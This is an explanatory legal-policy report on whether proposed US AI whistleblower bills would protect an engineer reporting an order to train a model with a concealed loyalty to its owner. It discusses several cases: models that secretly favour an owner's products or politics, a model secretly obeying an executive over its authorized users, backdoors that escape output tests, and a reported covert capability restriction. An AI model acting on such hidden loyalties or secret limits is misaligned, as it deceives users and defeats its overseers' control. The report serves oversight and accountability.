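# Would proposed US federal AI whistleblower laws protect a report of covert model manipulation?

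## What do the bills protect, and what order is tested against them?

A whistleblower law protects people from punishment for reporting wrongdoing or danger at work. The United States has no general law of this kind for private companies. Congress has instead written protections for one field at a time. The best-known example covers finance and followed the collapse of Enron. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these protections generally don't cover warnings about AI safety. Members of both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AI WPA) in May 2025. It would be the first federal whistleblower law written specifically for people who work on AI.

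Most discussion of the bill concerns dangerous models and stolen technology. But an executive at an AI company could also order staff to train a model to secretly favor the company's owner, and an engineer who receives the order might want to tell the government. Whether the bill would protect that engineer depends on a few definitions, and there is little sign that anyone drafted them with such an order in mind.

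### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would bar employers from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a worker for lawfully giving certain information to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a responsible person inside the company. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the Secretary reached no final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Workers could not waive these rights by contract.

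The bill would protect an AI worker against loss but offers no reward for a tip. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program has awarded informants more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

The bill also contains no rule about how to build, test or sell a model. Bullock and Arnold count this as a virtue, since a company can comply simply by not retaliating against whistleblowers. But it also means that an executive who ordered staff to bias a model in secret would not breach the AI WPA. A company that carried out the order and sold the model to millions of people would not breach it either, provided it did not retaliate against the engineer who reported it. The bill would apply only after a report and a reprisal. The Department of Labor or a court would then have to decide whether the report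 concerned something on the bill's list.

The list has three entries. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", roughly a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The other two, both called "AI violations", are a breach of federal law connected with AI and a failure to respond appropriately when AI may endanger public safety, public health or national security, provided the danger is "substantial and specific".

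A worker would not have to be right to be protected, because the bill also covers information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be one of the listed matters. Courts that apply similar words in other statutes, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 on corporate fraud, usually ask whether the employee actually held the belief and whether a reasonable person with the same training and the same facts could have held it. An engineer who reported an order to bias a model would therefore not lose protection merely because the executives had already withdrawn the order, or because the engineer had misread an innocent change to the training data. Some mistakes about the law would probably be excused too. But the worker must reasonably believe that the conduct constitutes a listed matter. An engineer who sensibly believes that a secret bias is dishonest would still have no protection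 if no reasonable person could take it for a security lapse, a breach of federal law or a mishandled danger.

### Where the bill came from and where it stands

The bill grew out of a dispute over the agreements OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked departing employees to sign. In May 2024 news broke that the company was pressing them to accept very broad promises not to disclose information about it or criticize it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold point out that the terms would have covered criticism based on public facts and would have had no end date. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms.

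In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about the confidentiality agreements and a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. The same year, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's agreements.

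The bill addresses both complaints. Its ban on signing rights away responds to the exit agreements, and its entry on dangers responds to the complaint about legal but risky conduct. In the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the sponsors say the bill is meant to address restrictive agreements, violations of law, and substantial dangers known only to the companies. Secret favoritism toward a model's owner played no part in this history. The bill could still cover it, because courts start from the words Congress enacts rather than the scandal that prompted them, but the legislative record would give courts little help in interpreting those words.

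Grassley introduced S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. On the same day Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 3460 in the House with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Further House support came mostly from Democrats. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025), a bill page from the American Institute of Physics, lists six Democratic cosponsors and one Republican.

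The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has the same eight definitions as the Senate bill, word for word, and the same rules on retaliation, enforcement and waiver. Only the sponsors and committees differ, so the engineer's report would be protected under both bills or neither.

Neither bill has moved far. The Senate referred its version to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the House referred its version to the Committee on Education and Workforce. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee instead, so he could not schedule a vote on his own bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter supporting the bill that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, sent to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate committee handling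 the bill. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, given its bipartisan backing and the lack of serious opposition from industry. On August 3, 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both bills as "Introduced".

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills do not carry over to the next. Unless both chambers pass the AI WPA before then and the president signs it, S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 will lapse. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the bill and take it through committee again, under a new Democratic majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The protections could also pass as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Grassley and Coons offered a nearly identical version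 as an amendment to that bill in June 2026. For now, the AI WPA protects nobody, but its wording is a guide to what a later law might cover.

### A hidden loyalty, and four versions of it

Developers build a large language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, they adjust billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. In the next stage, post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers, score the answers it produces, and adjust the weights again to make the kind of answer they want more likely. Much of what users notice about a chatbot comes from this stage, including its tone, what it refuses to do, and how it handles contested political questions.

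A hidden loyalty is a trained tendency of a model to serve a particular person or company, concealed from the model's users. A leadership order, in what follows, is an instruction from a company's executives to give a model such a tendency. (It has nothing to do with the executive orders that a US president signs.)

Companies can steer a chatbot through training or through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before each conversation. An employee can change a system prompt in minutes, and outsiders can often obtain and read it. A trained tendency is stored in the model's weights, where nobody can simply look it up, and an outsider who notices slanted answers will struggle to tell a deliberate bias from an accident of training. Staff who received the order to train the model that way know the bias was deliberate, which is the practical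 reason for wanting their reports.

A loyalty must be concealed to meet the definition of a hidden loyalty. A retailer may offer a chatbot under the label "our guide to our own products", and a political party may run one that argues for the party. Both chatbots are biased, and their bias may still be objectionable, but neither has a hidden loyalty, because users know whom the model serves and can discount its advice.

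How serious a hidden loyalty is and which laws apply to it depend on where the model is used. Four hypothetical cases cover the range of settings, and each starts with the same kind of order from leadership.

In the shopping case, a company markets an assistant as neutral, but the assistant secretly favors products that the company's owner sells. Someone who asks for a good vacuum cleaner sees the owner's brand listed first when an honest comparison would have put it third. The harm to each buyer is small, but there may be millions of buyers.

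In the politics case, a general-purpose chatbot secretly slants its answers to favor its owner's reputation or political interests. Users who ask about a lawsuit against the owner, or a candidate the owner supports, get a softened account. The slant may not cause anyone to lose money, and much of what the chatbot writes may be opinion.

In the government case, a federal agency buys a model to help its staff with analysis and advice, and the model secretly favors the owner's companies. An official who asks it to compare possible suppliers receives a slanted comparison. The victim here is a public body that has paid for the model and may spend public money based on its advice.

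In the concealed-control case, a model does security-critical work, such as guarding access to sensitive systems, and secretly follows an executive's instructions over those of the people authorized to direct it. This differs in kind from the other cases, where the model slants its advice, because someone outside the chain of authority can make the model act.

### The nearest public episodes

No public episode fully matches the scenario. The closest involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025, Grok repeatedly gave answers that favored Musk or followed instructions users did not know about.

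The first case came in February 2025, when users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI had made it without asking anyone, and that "Elon was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out.

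In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of Musk's social network X. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's internal policies. In a statement that appears in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI added that the employee had bypassed its review of prompt changes. The company promised new checks. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* discusses the February and May incidents together and notes that people had wondered since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with its answers for political reasons.

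If xAI's account of these two incidents is true, they are nearly the opposite of a leadership order, because a junior person changed the model's instructions and the leadership undid it. But the account comes only from xAI, which did not name either employee in these statements, and the public has no independent finding to check it against. Both incidents also involved a system prompt rather than training, which is why xAI could undo the changes so quickly and why, in the February case, users could catch the line.

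The episode that most resembles a hidden loyalty came in July 2025 with the release of Grok 4. When asked for an opinion on a divisive subject, the model sometimes searched for Musk's views before it answered. Willison (2025), a software developer, reports in *Grok* that he reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and Grok searched X for Musk's posts about it and answered "Israel". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), other users saw the same pattern on abortion and immigration, but a question about the best kind of mango produced no search for Musk.

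Willison looked for an instruction and found none. Grok would repeat its system prompt on request, and the prompt did not mention Musk. It told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy and to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had reported days before that the wording about the media led users to complain of a shift to the right. Small changes in the question also changed Grok's response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and produced a long comparison of both sides. Another user saw it look up its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". Willison's best guess was that Grok had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and that its reasoning went from there to Musk's opinions without anyone intending it.

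xAI gave much the same explanation. It said the model had no opinion of its own, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". xAI called this the wrong policy for a truth-seeking AI, promised to fix the underlying model, and added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

Willison's check is good evidence against an instruction in the system prompt, but it cannot rule out something in the training, and xAI had not published the technical documentation that other large developers release with their models. The innocent explanation is still plausible. Grok showed the searches to users in its displayed reasoning, and the behavior depended on how the question was phrased. Both facts make a deliberate secret less likely. The episode shows that a model can defer to its owner without any known order to do so,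 so slanted answers alone give an outsider only weak evidence of an order.

In November 2025 Grok went further and praised Musk absurdly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* collected posts in which Grok ranked Musk above LeBron James for fitness and above Albert Einstein for intelligence. Many of the posts then disappeared. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had goaded the chatbot into it. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* noted that many of the prompts had been open-ended, which weakens Musk's explanation but doesn't establish another. The praise was also too obvious to work well as a hidden loyalty.

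None of these episodes has produced public evidence that xAI's leadership ordered staff to train a concealed bias toward Musk. *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), an Associated Press article in The Star, notes that Musk has been open about wanting a chatbot that challenges what he regards as the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy. By announcing that political aim, he has disclosed at least part of Grok's slant.

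Two more recent episodes each come closer in one respect. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in a California state court. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports Kim's allegation that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leadership. Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) says that Kim worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias after it likened itself to Hitler in July 2025. The complaint describes his supervisor, the cofounder Jimmy Ba, as hostile to safety work, and contrasts Ba with Musk. These are one party's allegations, and they concern neglect of safety, not an order to favor anyone. But an insider who worked on a model's political bias, raised concerns with superiors and then lost his job closely resembles the person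 the AI WPA is meant to protect.

The other episode concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and nobody disputes that the company acted on purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic made the model give weaker help with requests related to building highly capable AI, without telling the users concerned. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic had described the restriction in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic had made the safeguards visible by June 11, according to an update to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

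The restriction limited a class of requests. It was not a hidden loyalty as defined here, because it did not tilt answers toward a person or a company's products. But it shows that a leading developer can decide, as a matter of policy, to make a model behave differently from what its users would assume. It also shows that disclosure can be partial, since Anthropic described the restriction in a long technical document but did not tell users when they asked a question. Critics were able to object within days because they could read that document. A hidden loyalty would not be documented publicly, so the public would depend on someone inside the company to report it.

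## Is a hidden loyalty an "AI security vulnerability"?

The bill defines "AI security vulnerability" narrowly, and on the most natural reading a hidden loyalty falls outside the definition. The exceptions are mostly cases where leadership's order to create the loyalty also leaves the model open to theft. An engineer who wanted to report such an order might still look first at the bill's entry on security, since many security specialists would call a model that secretly works for someone else a security problem.

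### What the definition covers

The U.S. Senate bill defines an AI security vulnerability as a "failure or lapse in security" that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means".

Much of this wording is broad. "Could potentially allow" covers a weakness that nobody has exploited or tried to exploit, such as a contractor's password that still works months after the contract ended. Whoever might get the technology could be a foreign government, an American rival or a member of the company's own staff. "Other means" would include bribing an employee or finding weights that someone had posted online by mistake. Combined with the reasonable-belief rule, this wording would give an engineer who reported sloppy protection of a leading model an easy case.

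The definition is broad about how the technology might get out and who might get it, but it still requires that someone be able to acquire it. When executives order staff to give a model a hidden loyalty, the company holds the weights before and after, and nobody else gains a copy. It is also hard to identify a security failure, because the staff who changed the model had permission to change it.

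Commentators have read the definition as a provision about theft. Bullock and Arnold describe it as covering lapses that could let foreign countries or other bad actors steal model weights or "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished techniques behind a model. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, paraphrases it as "unauthorized acquisition" through theft or "other illicit means". Neither "unauthorized" nor "illicit" is in the bill, but a court might well infer that limit, because courts often read a general phrase that follows a specific one as covering only things of the same kind.

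The chief sponsor's concerns suggest the same reading. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*, Grassley and another senator wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese efforts to obtain their technology. The letter is weak evidence of what the bill means because it was sent after the bill was introduced, but nothing in the bill's text contradicts that reading.

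### Stolen models and corrupted models

Security specialists traditionally try to protect three things: confidentiality (information stays away from people who shouldn't have it), integrity (nobody has tampered with a system or its data), and availability (the system works when people need it). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these ideas to AI. It gives the theft of a model's weights as an example of a threat to confidentiality, and a backdoor as an example of a threat to integrity. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone trains into a model and that a particular trigger can set off.

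A thief can copy an honest model without changing it, and a company whose model no spy could steal can still train it to favor the company's owner and sell it to millions of people. The bill's definition covers weak protection against theft. It does not mention integrity, which is what a hidden loyalty compromises.

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a secret modification ordered by a company's leaders would breach integrity even if it were fully authorized inside the company. They warn that a chief executive could plant secret loyalties in very capable models, and they note that senior leaders can often override security controls or pass off unusual access as a business need. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for AI researchers, also lists an executive at an AI company among the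 people a model might secretly serve. It adds that researchers can already train such loyalties into openly available models in ways that escape tests of the models' outputs.

The bill's narrower focus matches much of the earlier work on AI security. An influential study by the research nonprofit RAND (2024) on protecting the weights of leading models covered only theft, copying and mimicry. RAND acknowledged that integrity mattered but left it out of scope. A follow-up from RAND (2026) extended the framework to algorithmic secrets, which also concerns confidentiality.

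### Could secret command over a model count as acquiring it?

The concealed-control case offers the best argument that a hidden loyalty could qualify, because acquiring something can mean gaining control of it as well as taking possession. If an executive at the developer secretly commands a model that guards a defense contractor's computer systems, then on this argument the executive has acquired the model by "other means", and the hidden loyalty is the lapse in security that made this possible.

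One difficulty is that the developer built the model and already has it. An engineer could reply that the executive and the company are legally separate, so an executive who makes a model serve them personally has taken something from the company as well as from the customer. That argument has some merit if the executive acted without the board's knowledge, but very little if the leadership as a whole gave the order for the company's benefit, because the company is then using its own property, even if dishonestly.

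The other difficulty is that the bill covers only the acquisition of advanced AI, while command over the contractor's model mainly gives the executive access to the contractor's files and systems.

Both difficulties disappear if the model guards an AI company's own unreleased models and would secretly let one executive copy them without authorization. The hidden loyalty would then be a security flaw that exposes state-of-the-art AI to unauthorized copying, and a report of it would clearly fit the definition. This scenario is plausible because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, leading AI companies already use models to help with their programming, so a corrupted model could end up working on the systems that protect its successors.

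The argument does nothing for the shopping, politics and government cases, where nobody gains command of the model.

### Could weak access controls bring the order in?

A different argument is based on how the staff were able to change the model. If two or three people can alter a leading model without anyone else's approval, perhaps they could also steal a copy of it. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the engineers who train models have direct access to both the training process and the weights. The engineer could report the loose controls as the vulnerability and describe the leadership order as the event that revealed them.

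This could work, but only with particular facts. Someone who can change a model can't always copy it. An engineer may add examples to the post-training data and start a training run on the company's servers without handling the weights. RAND notes that most uses of the weights don't require flexible access to read all of them, so a company can provide interfaces that resist copying. The weights of leading models also take up terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice. A whistleblower would therefore need grounds to believe that someone involved could get the weights out, and would also need to identify a lapse, such as a missing approval or an account with more access than its holder should have.

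The bill's definition fits manipulation by a rogue employee better than manipulation ordered by a company's leadership, because a lapse is harder to find when the order is authorized. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies require several people to approve changes to training data and keep logs that nobody can alter. These controls were not meant to stop the leadership. If the leadership gives its order to the usual team through the usual channels, every approval may be in place and every log accurate. In xAI's account of the May 2025 Grok incident, by contrast, an employee got around the company's review. That is at least a lapse, although a change to a system prompt doesn't expose the weights.

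However, attempts to keep the project secret may help the engineer. Executives who want few people to know about it might exempt it from review, switch off the logs, or move a copy of the model somewhere with fewer safeguards. Any of these steps could let someone take the model unnoticed. The engineer would then have a security lapse to report, and it would still be a lapse if the chief executive had approved it.

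Even so, the protection would cover only what the engineer disclosed about the safeguards. If one email described both the missing logs and the secret bias, the company could claim that it fired the engineer over the bias. The bill deals with this fairly well because it borrows the burdens of proof from the law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The engineer would only have to show that the protected part of the email contributed to the firing. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway. But the argument about access controls would not help an engineer who reported only the bias.

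### Which AI systems count?

A security lapse also has to threaten "emerging artificial intelligence technology." The bill limits this to an "artificial system" whose performance, complexity or autonomy is at least comparable to what people generally consider state-of-the-art at the time of the lapse. One of the three qualities is enough. A leading developer's main model would qualify, but a shopping assistant that runs on a small, cheap model probably would not. Because the comparison is made at the time of the lapse, a model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year. The bill sets no numerical test and names no agency to decide which systems qualify.

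The bill also excludes from "artificial system" any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", and gives a word processor and a map navigation system as examples. The same words appear in the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law on the government's own use of AI. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) told federal agencies applying those words to check whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes apart from AI. The exclusion would probably cover an ordinary word processor that uses AI to correct spelling, but not one that people use mainly for its AI.

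This guidance governs federal purchasing and would not bind a court in a whistleblower case, but it is a sensible reading of identical words. Under it, the "common commercial product" exclusion would not cover a stand-alone chatbot, because AI is its main purpose. The shopping case is uncertain. If the company sells the assistant as a separate product, it would still count as an artificial system. If the company builds the assistant into a popular retail app, alongside payments and delivery tracking, the exclusion would probably apply to the app. The engineer could still argue that the model inside the app is a separate system, particularly since the ordered change was made before the model reached any product.

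For the shopping case it matters more whether this exclusion also narrows the bill's "AI violations", because those offer the engineer a better chance. They have no state-of-the-art threshold and cover "artificial intelligence" in general. But the bill gives five definitions of artificial intelligence, and four of them begin with "an artificial system":

- (A) a system that handles unpredictable tasks without much human oversight, or learns from data
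- (B) a system that solves tasks requiring humanlike abilities such as perception or planning
- (C) a system designed to think or act like a human
- (E) a system designed to act rationally

If the retail app is not an artificial system, it cannot meet any of these. Definition (D), however, doesn't use the term "artificial system". It covers "a set of techniques, including machine learning", that approximate a cognitive task. Post-training is machine learning, so an order to bias the assistant through post-training would concern artificial intelligence under (D), whatever product the assistant ended up in.

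The company could object that (D) would then leave the exclusion with no effect, a result courts try to avoid, since almost every product with AI inside it uses machine learning. But the exclusion would still affect security vulnerabilities, where only an artificial system counts and (D) offers no way around it. The bill also introduces its five definitions with the word "includes", which normally means that a list is not complete.

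The awkward fit probably comes from copying text from two earlier laws. The five definitions match the defense act for fiscal year 2019, as it appears in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, while the exclusion comes from the 2022 law. The bill keeps the 2022 law's reference to an "agency business process", although the bill is about private employers. In federal purchasing rules, the exclusion spares officials from treating every word processor as an AI project. It is hard to see why Congress would want to deny protection to a worker because the unlawful AI was inside a popular app. The exclusion therefore probably does not narrow "AI violation" in the shopping case.

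### Definitions that do cover tampering

Congress has had broader language available. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, would have set up a voluntary database of AI security and safety incidents. It defined an "artificial intelligence security vulnerability" as a weakness "that could be exploited by a third party to subvert, without authorization," an AI system's "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Its examples included data poisoning, or planting harmful examples in a model's training data. Staff ordered by leadership to give a model a hidden loyalty might use much the same method.

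That definition includes integrity, but the words "third party" and "without authorization" would make it hard to apply to a company's own executives. They are not third parties to the company they run, and they can authorize changes to its models. The concealed-control case is more likely to qualify, because an executive at the developer is an outsider to the customer, and the customer never agreed to obey that executive. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress, and it contained no protection for whistleblowers.

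Existing law has a more general definition. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), at 6 U.S.C. 650, which sets out terms for the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines a "security vulnerability" as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Security controls protect against "an unauthorized effort to adversely affect the confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of an information system. This covers tampering and does not require a third party, so an insider could be responsible. A procedure that let one executive skip every review might itself be a vulnerability.

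That leaves the word "unauthorized", which also appears in the FRONTIER Act, a separate federal proposal that refers to "unauthorized modification" of model weights. An engineer would have to argue that the order lacked authority, either because the board had forbidden such changes or because permission had to come from the customer. The Code's definition of an "incident" instead covers events that jeopardize an information system "without lawful authority", and an executive's approval doesn't make an act lawful.

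## Would the order break a federal law?

The engineer has a better chance under the first half of the U.S. Senate bill's definition of "AI violation," which covers "any violation of Federal law, including rules and regulations," that is "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The definition sets no minimum seriousness for these violations, so a crime, a civil wrong and a breach of an agency's rule would all count. The required link to AI is also loose. Post-training is part of development and selling a model is part of deployment, so an unlawful order to create a hidden loyalty would qualify at either stage. The engineer would not have to show any danger to the public, which only the other half of the definition requires.

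Finding a violation is hard because no federal statute appears to ban hidden loyalties by name, and none requires AI models in general to be neutral or honest. The engineer would have to connect the order to a law that Congress wrote for something else, such as advertising, fraud, government contracts, elections or hacking. Bullock and Arnold note that after a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might stretch some broad American criminal laws to cover AI misconduct, but that it may be highly uncertain whether the misconduct is illegal.

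Here, a law is a strong fit if the facts would ordinarily satisfy every element of it, an arguable fit if at least one element is open to serious dispute, and a weak fit if an element is probably missing. A weak fit probably isn't enough to protect the engineer, but an arguable fit may be, because the bill requires a reasonable belief rather than a proven violation.

### The shopping case with a promise of neutrality

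Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bars "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and still applies the test for deception from its 1983 policy statement (FTC, 1983). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled.

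Suppose the company advertises its shopping assistant by saying "We never favor any brand, including our owner's", after leadership has ordered staff to train it to favor its owner's brand. The claim is false, and a reasonable shopper would take it literally because it is specific, unlike the obvious exaggeration, or "puffery", that the FTC generally ignores. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or if the seller knew it was false. The leadership order would be good evidence of that knowledge.

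Section 5 is a strong fit here, and none of the company's possible defenses is very good. It could call its rankings opinions, which the FTC tends to leave alone. But the 1983 statement makes an exception for opinions that are not honestly held or that misrepresent their basis, and a ranking that staff adjusted to sell the owner's vacuum cleaners fits both descriptions. The company could point to a sentence about "commercial considerations" in its terms of service, but fine print usually doesn't correct a misleading headline. Showing that the marketing team believed the slogan wouldn't help either, because motive is irrelevant to liability for deception, as Sayyed (2026) notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*.

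A more specific rule may also apply. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for companies suspected of faking reviews, reproduces the Consumer Review Rule, which took full effect in October 2024. One section forbids a business from misrepresenting that a "website, organization, or entity" it controls provides independent reviews or opinions about a category of products that includes its own. The letter gives the example of a group of trampoline sellers who also ran review sites that claimed to be unbiased. An assistant that secretly recommends its owner's vacuum cleaners deceives buyers in much the same way. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

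The engineer would have to rely on that one section because, according to the FTC's published answers about the rule, no other part of it applies to endorsements by entities. Whether the section applies here is uncertain for two reasons. First, the FTC does not seem to have applied it to an AI assistant, although a company that offers one through its website would have little basis for claiming surprise. Second, the section covers products that the business itself "sells". If one company runs the assistant and its owner sells the vacuum cleaners through another, the FTC would have to show that the seller controls the assistant and made the false claim about it. The rule therefore arguably applies, and is a useful addition to section 5.

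### The shopping case with silence

If the company never mentions neutrality, the engineer would have to argue that it misled people by omission. For example, the company might advertise an assistant that "helps you find the right product" without saying how the assistant ranks products.

Under the 1983 statement, leaving something out is deceptive only when customers need the information to keep a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation from misleading them. The FTC can sometimes presume what customers expected but otherwise needs evidence. Materiality is easier to establish, because the FTC has treated information about a product's purpose as material. It also presumes materiality when a seller knew that an ordinary customer would need the missing fact, and executives who take trouble to hide a bias probably think customers would mind it.

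The difficulty is what shoppers expect. Shoppers know that supermarkets put their own brands at eye level, and they may expect something similar from a retailer's assistant. The FTC investigated whether Google unfairly favored its own services in search results, and in 2013 it closed the investigation without bringing a case on that point. The investigation was mainly about competition, so it doesn't settle whether undisclosed favoritism can deceive customers, but it shows that the agency has not treated favoritism as unlawful in itself. However, under FTC policy (2016), an advertisement that looks like something else, such as a news story, can mislead people about its source even if every sentence in it is true. A planted recommendation in an ordinary-looking answer is similar, especially if users don't know that the assistant's owner makes vacuum cleaners.

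Unlike with most products, customers can also ask a chatbot about itself, and some will ask whether it favors any brand. If staff trained it to answer no, or left it to give a standard assurance of impartiality, the company has made a false statement through its product, not just failed to disclose the bias. An engineer who worked on the training data might know exactly what the chatbot would answer.

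A policy statement that the FTC proposed on July 1, 2026, on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, would help with the silent case. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's premise is that AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to do what users ask as faithfully as the technology allows. A company may therefore deceive users if it deliberately steers a system toward an objective they did not request and would not expect. The FTC does not have the same concern about ordinary errors, or hallucinations. A company could avoid liability by disclosing the objective, but the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect.

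If that premise is right, every AI company has already made something like a promise of neutrality, and the shopping case in which the company stays silent becomes much like the one in which it uses a slogan. The FTC (2026) presented the proposal as a response to "undisclosed ideological objectives" and to state laws, such as Colorado's, that it thinks push companies to alter their models' answers, but the reasoning does not depend on ideology. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* describes it as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes it as a theory about steering outputs away from what consumers reasonably expect. A secret aim of selling the owner's products fits both descriptions.

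The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would not bind anyone even in final form, so an engineer could not report a breach of it as a violation of federal law. The report would have to allege a violation of section 5 itself. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment on the proposal until July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

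Sayyed's comment contains the most useful criticism here. He argues that the FTC can't infer one promise for a whole industry from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which he regards as puffery. He says it would need surveys or similar evidence of what customers understood each company to be claiming. The FTC cites a finding that people accept AI answers without checking more than 90% of the time, but Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on the answers without showing what they believe about the training. He also points out that the FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once but hasn't explained which undisclosed objectives defeat customers' expectations.

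The shopping case withstands these objections better than the FTC's own examples. Sayyed would limit the theory to matters that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or avoided specified data. The FTC could prove from the company's records that staff trained an assistant to move one brand up its rankings, without deciding which vacuum cleaner is best. Sayyed grants that customers may plausibly care whether a system is built to answer their question or to advance an undisclosed agenda. He also notes that the FTC is supposed to be cautious about cheap, frequently used products that customers can easily evaluate. Many chatbots are cheap and constantly used, but customers can't easily evaluate a well-hidden bias from the answers.

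Section 5 also bars "unfair" practices, so the engineer has a fallback that doesn't depend on any statement. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, and shoppers can't avoid a bias they don't know about. The FTC would still have to show a loss, which could be difficult if the owner's vacuum cleaner was about as good as its rivals and cost the same.

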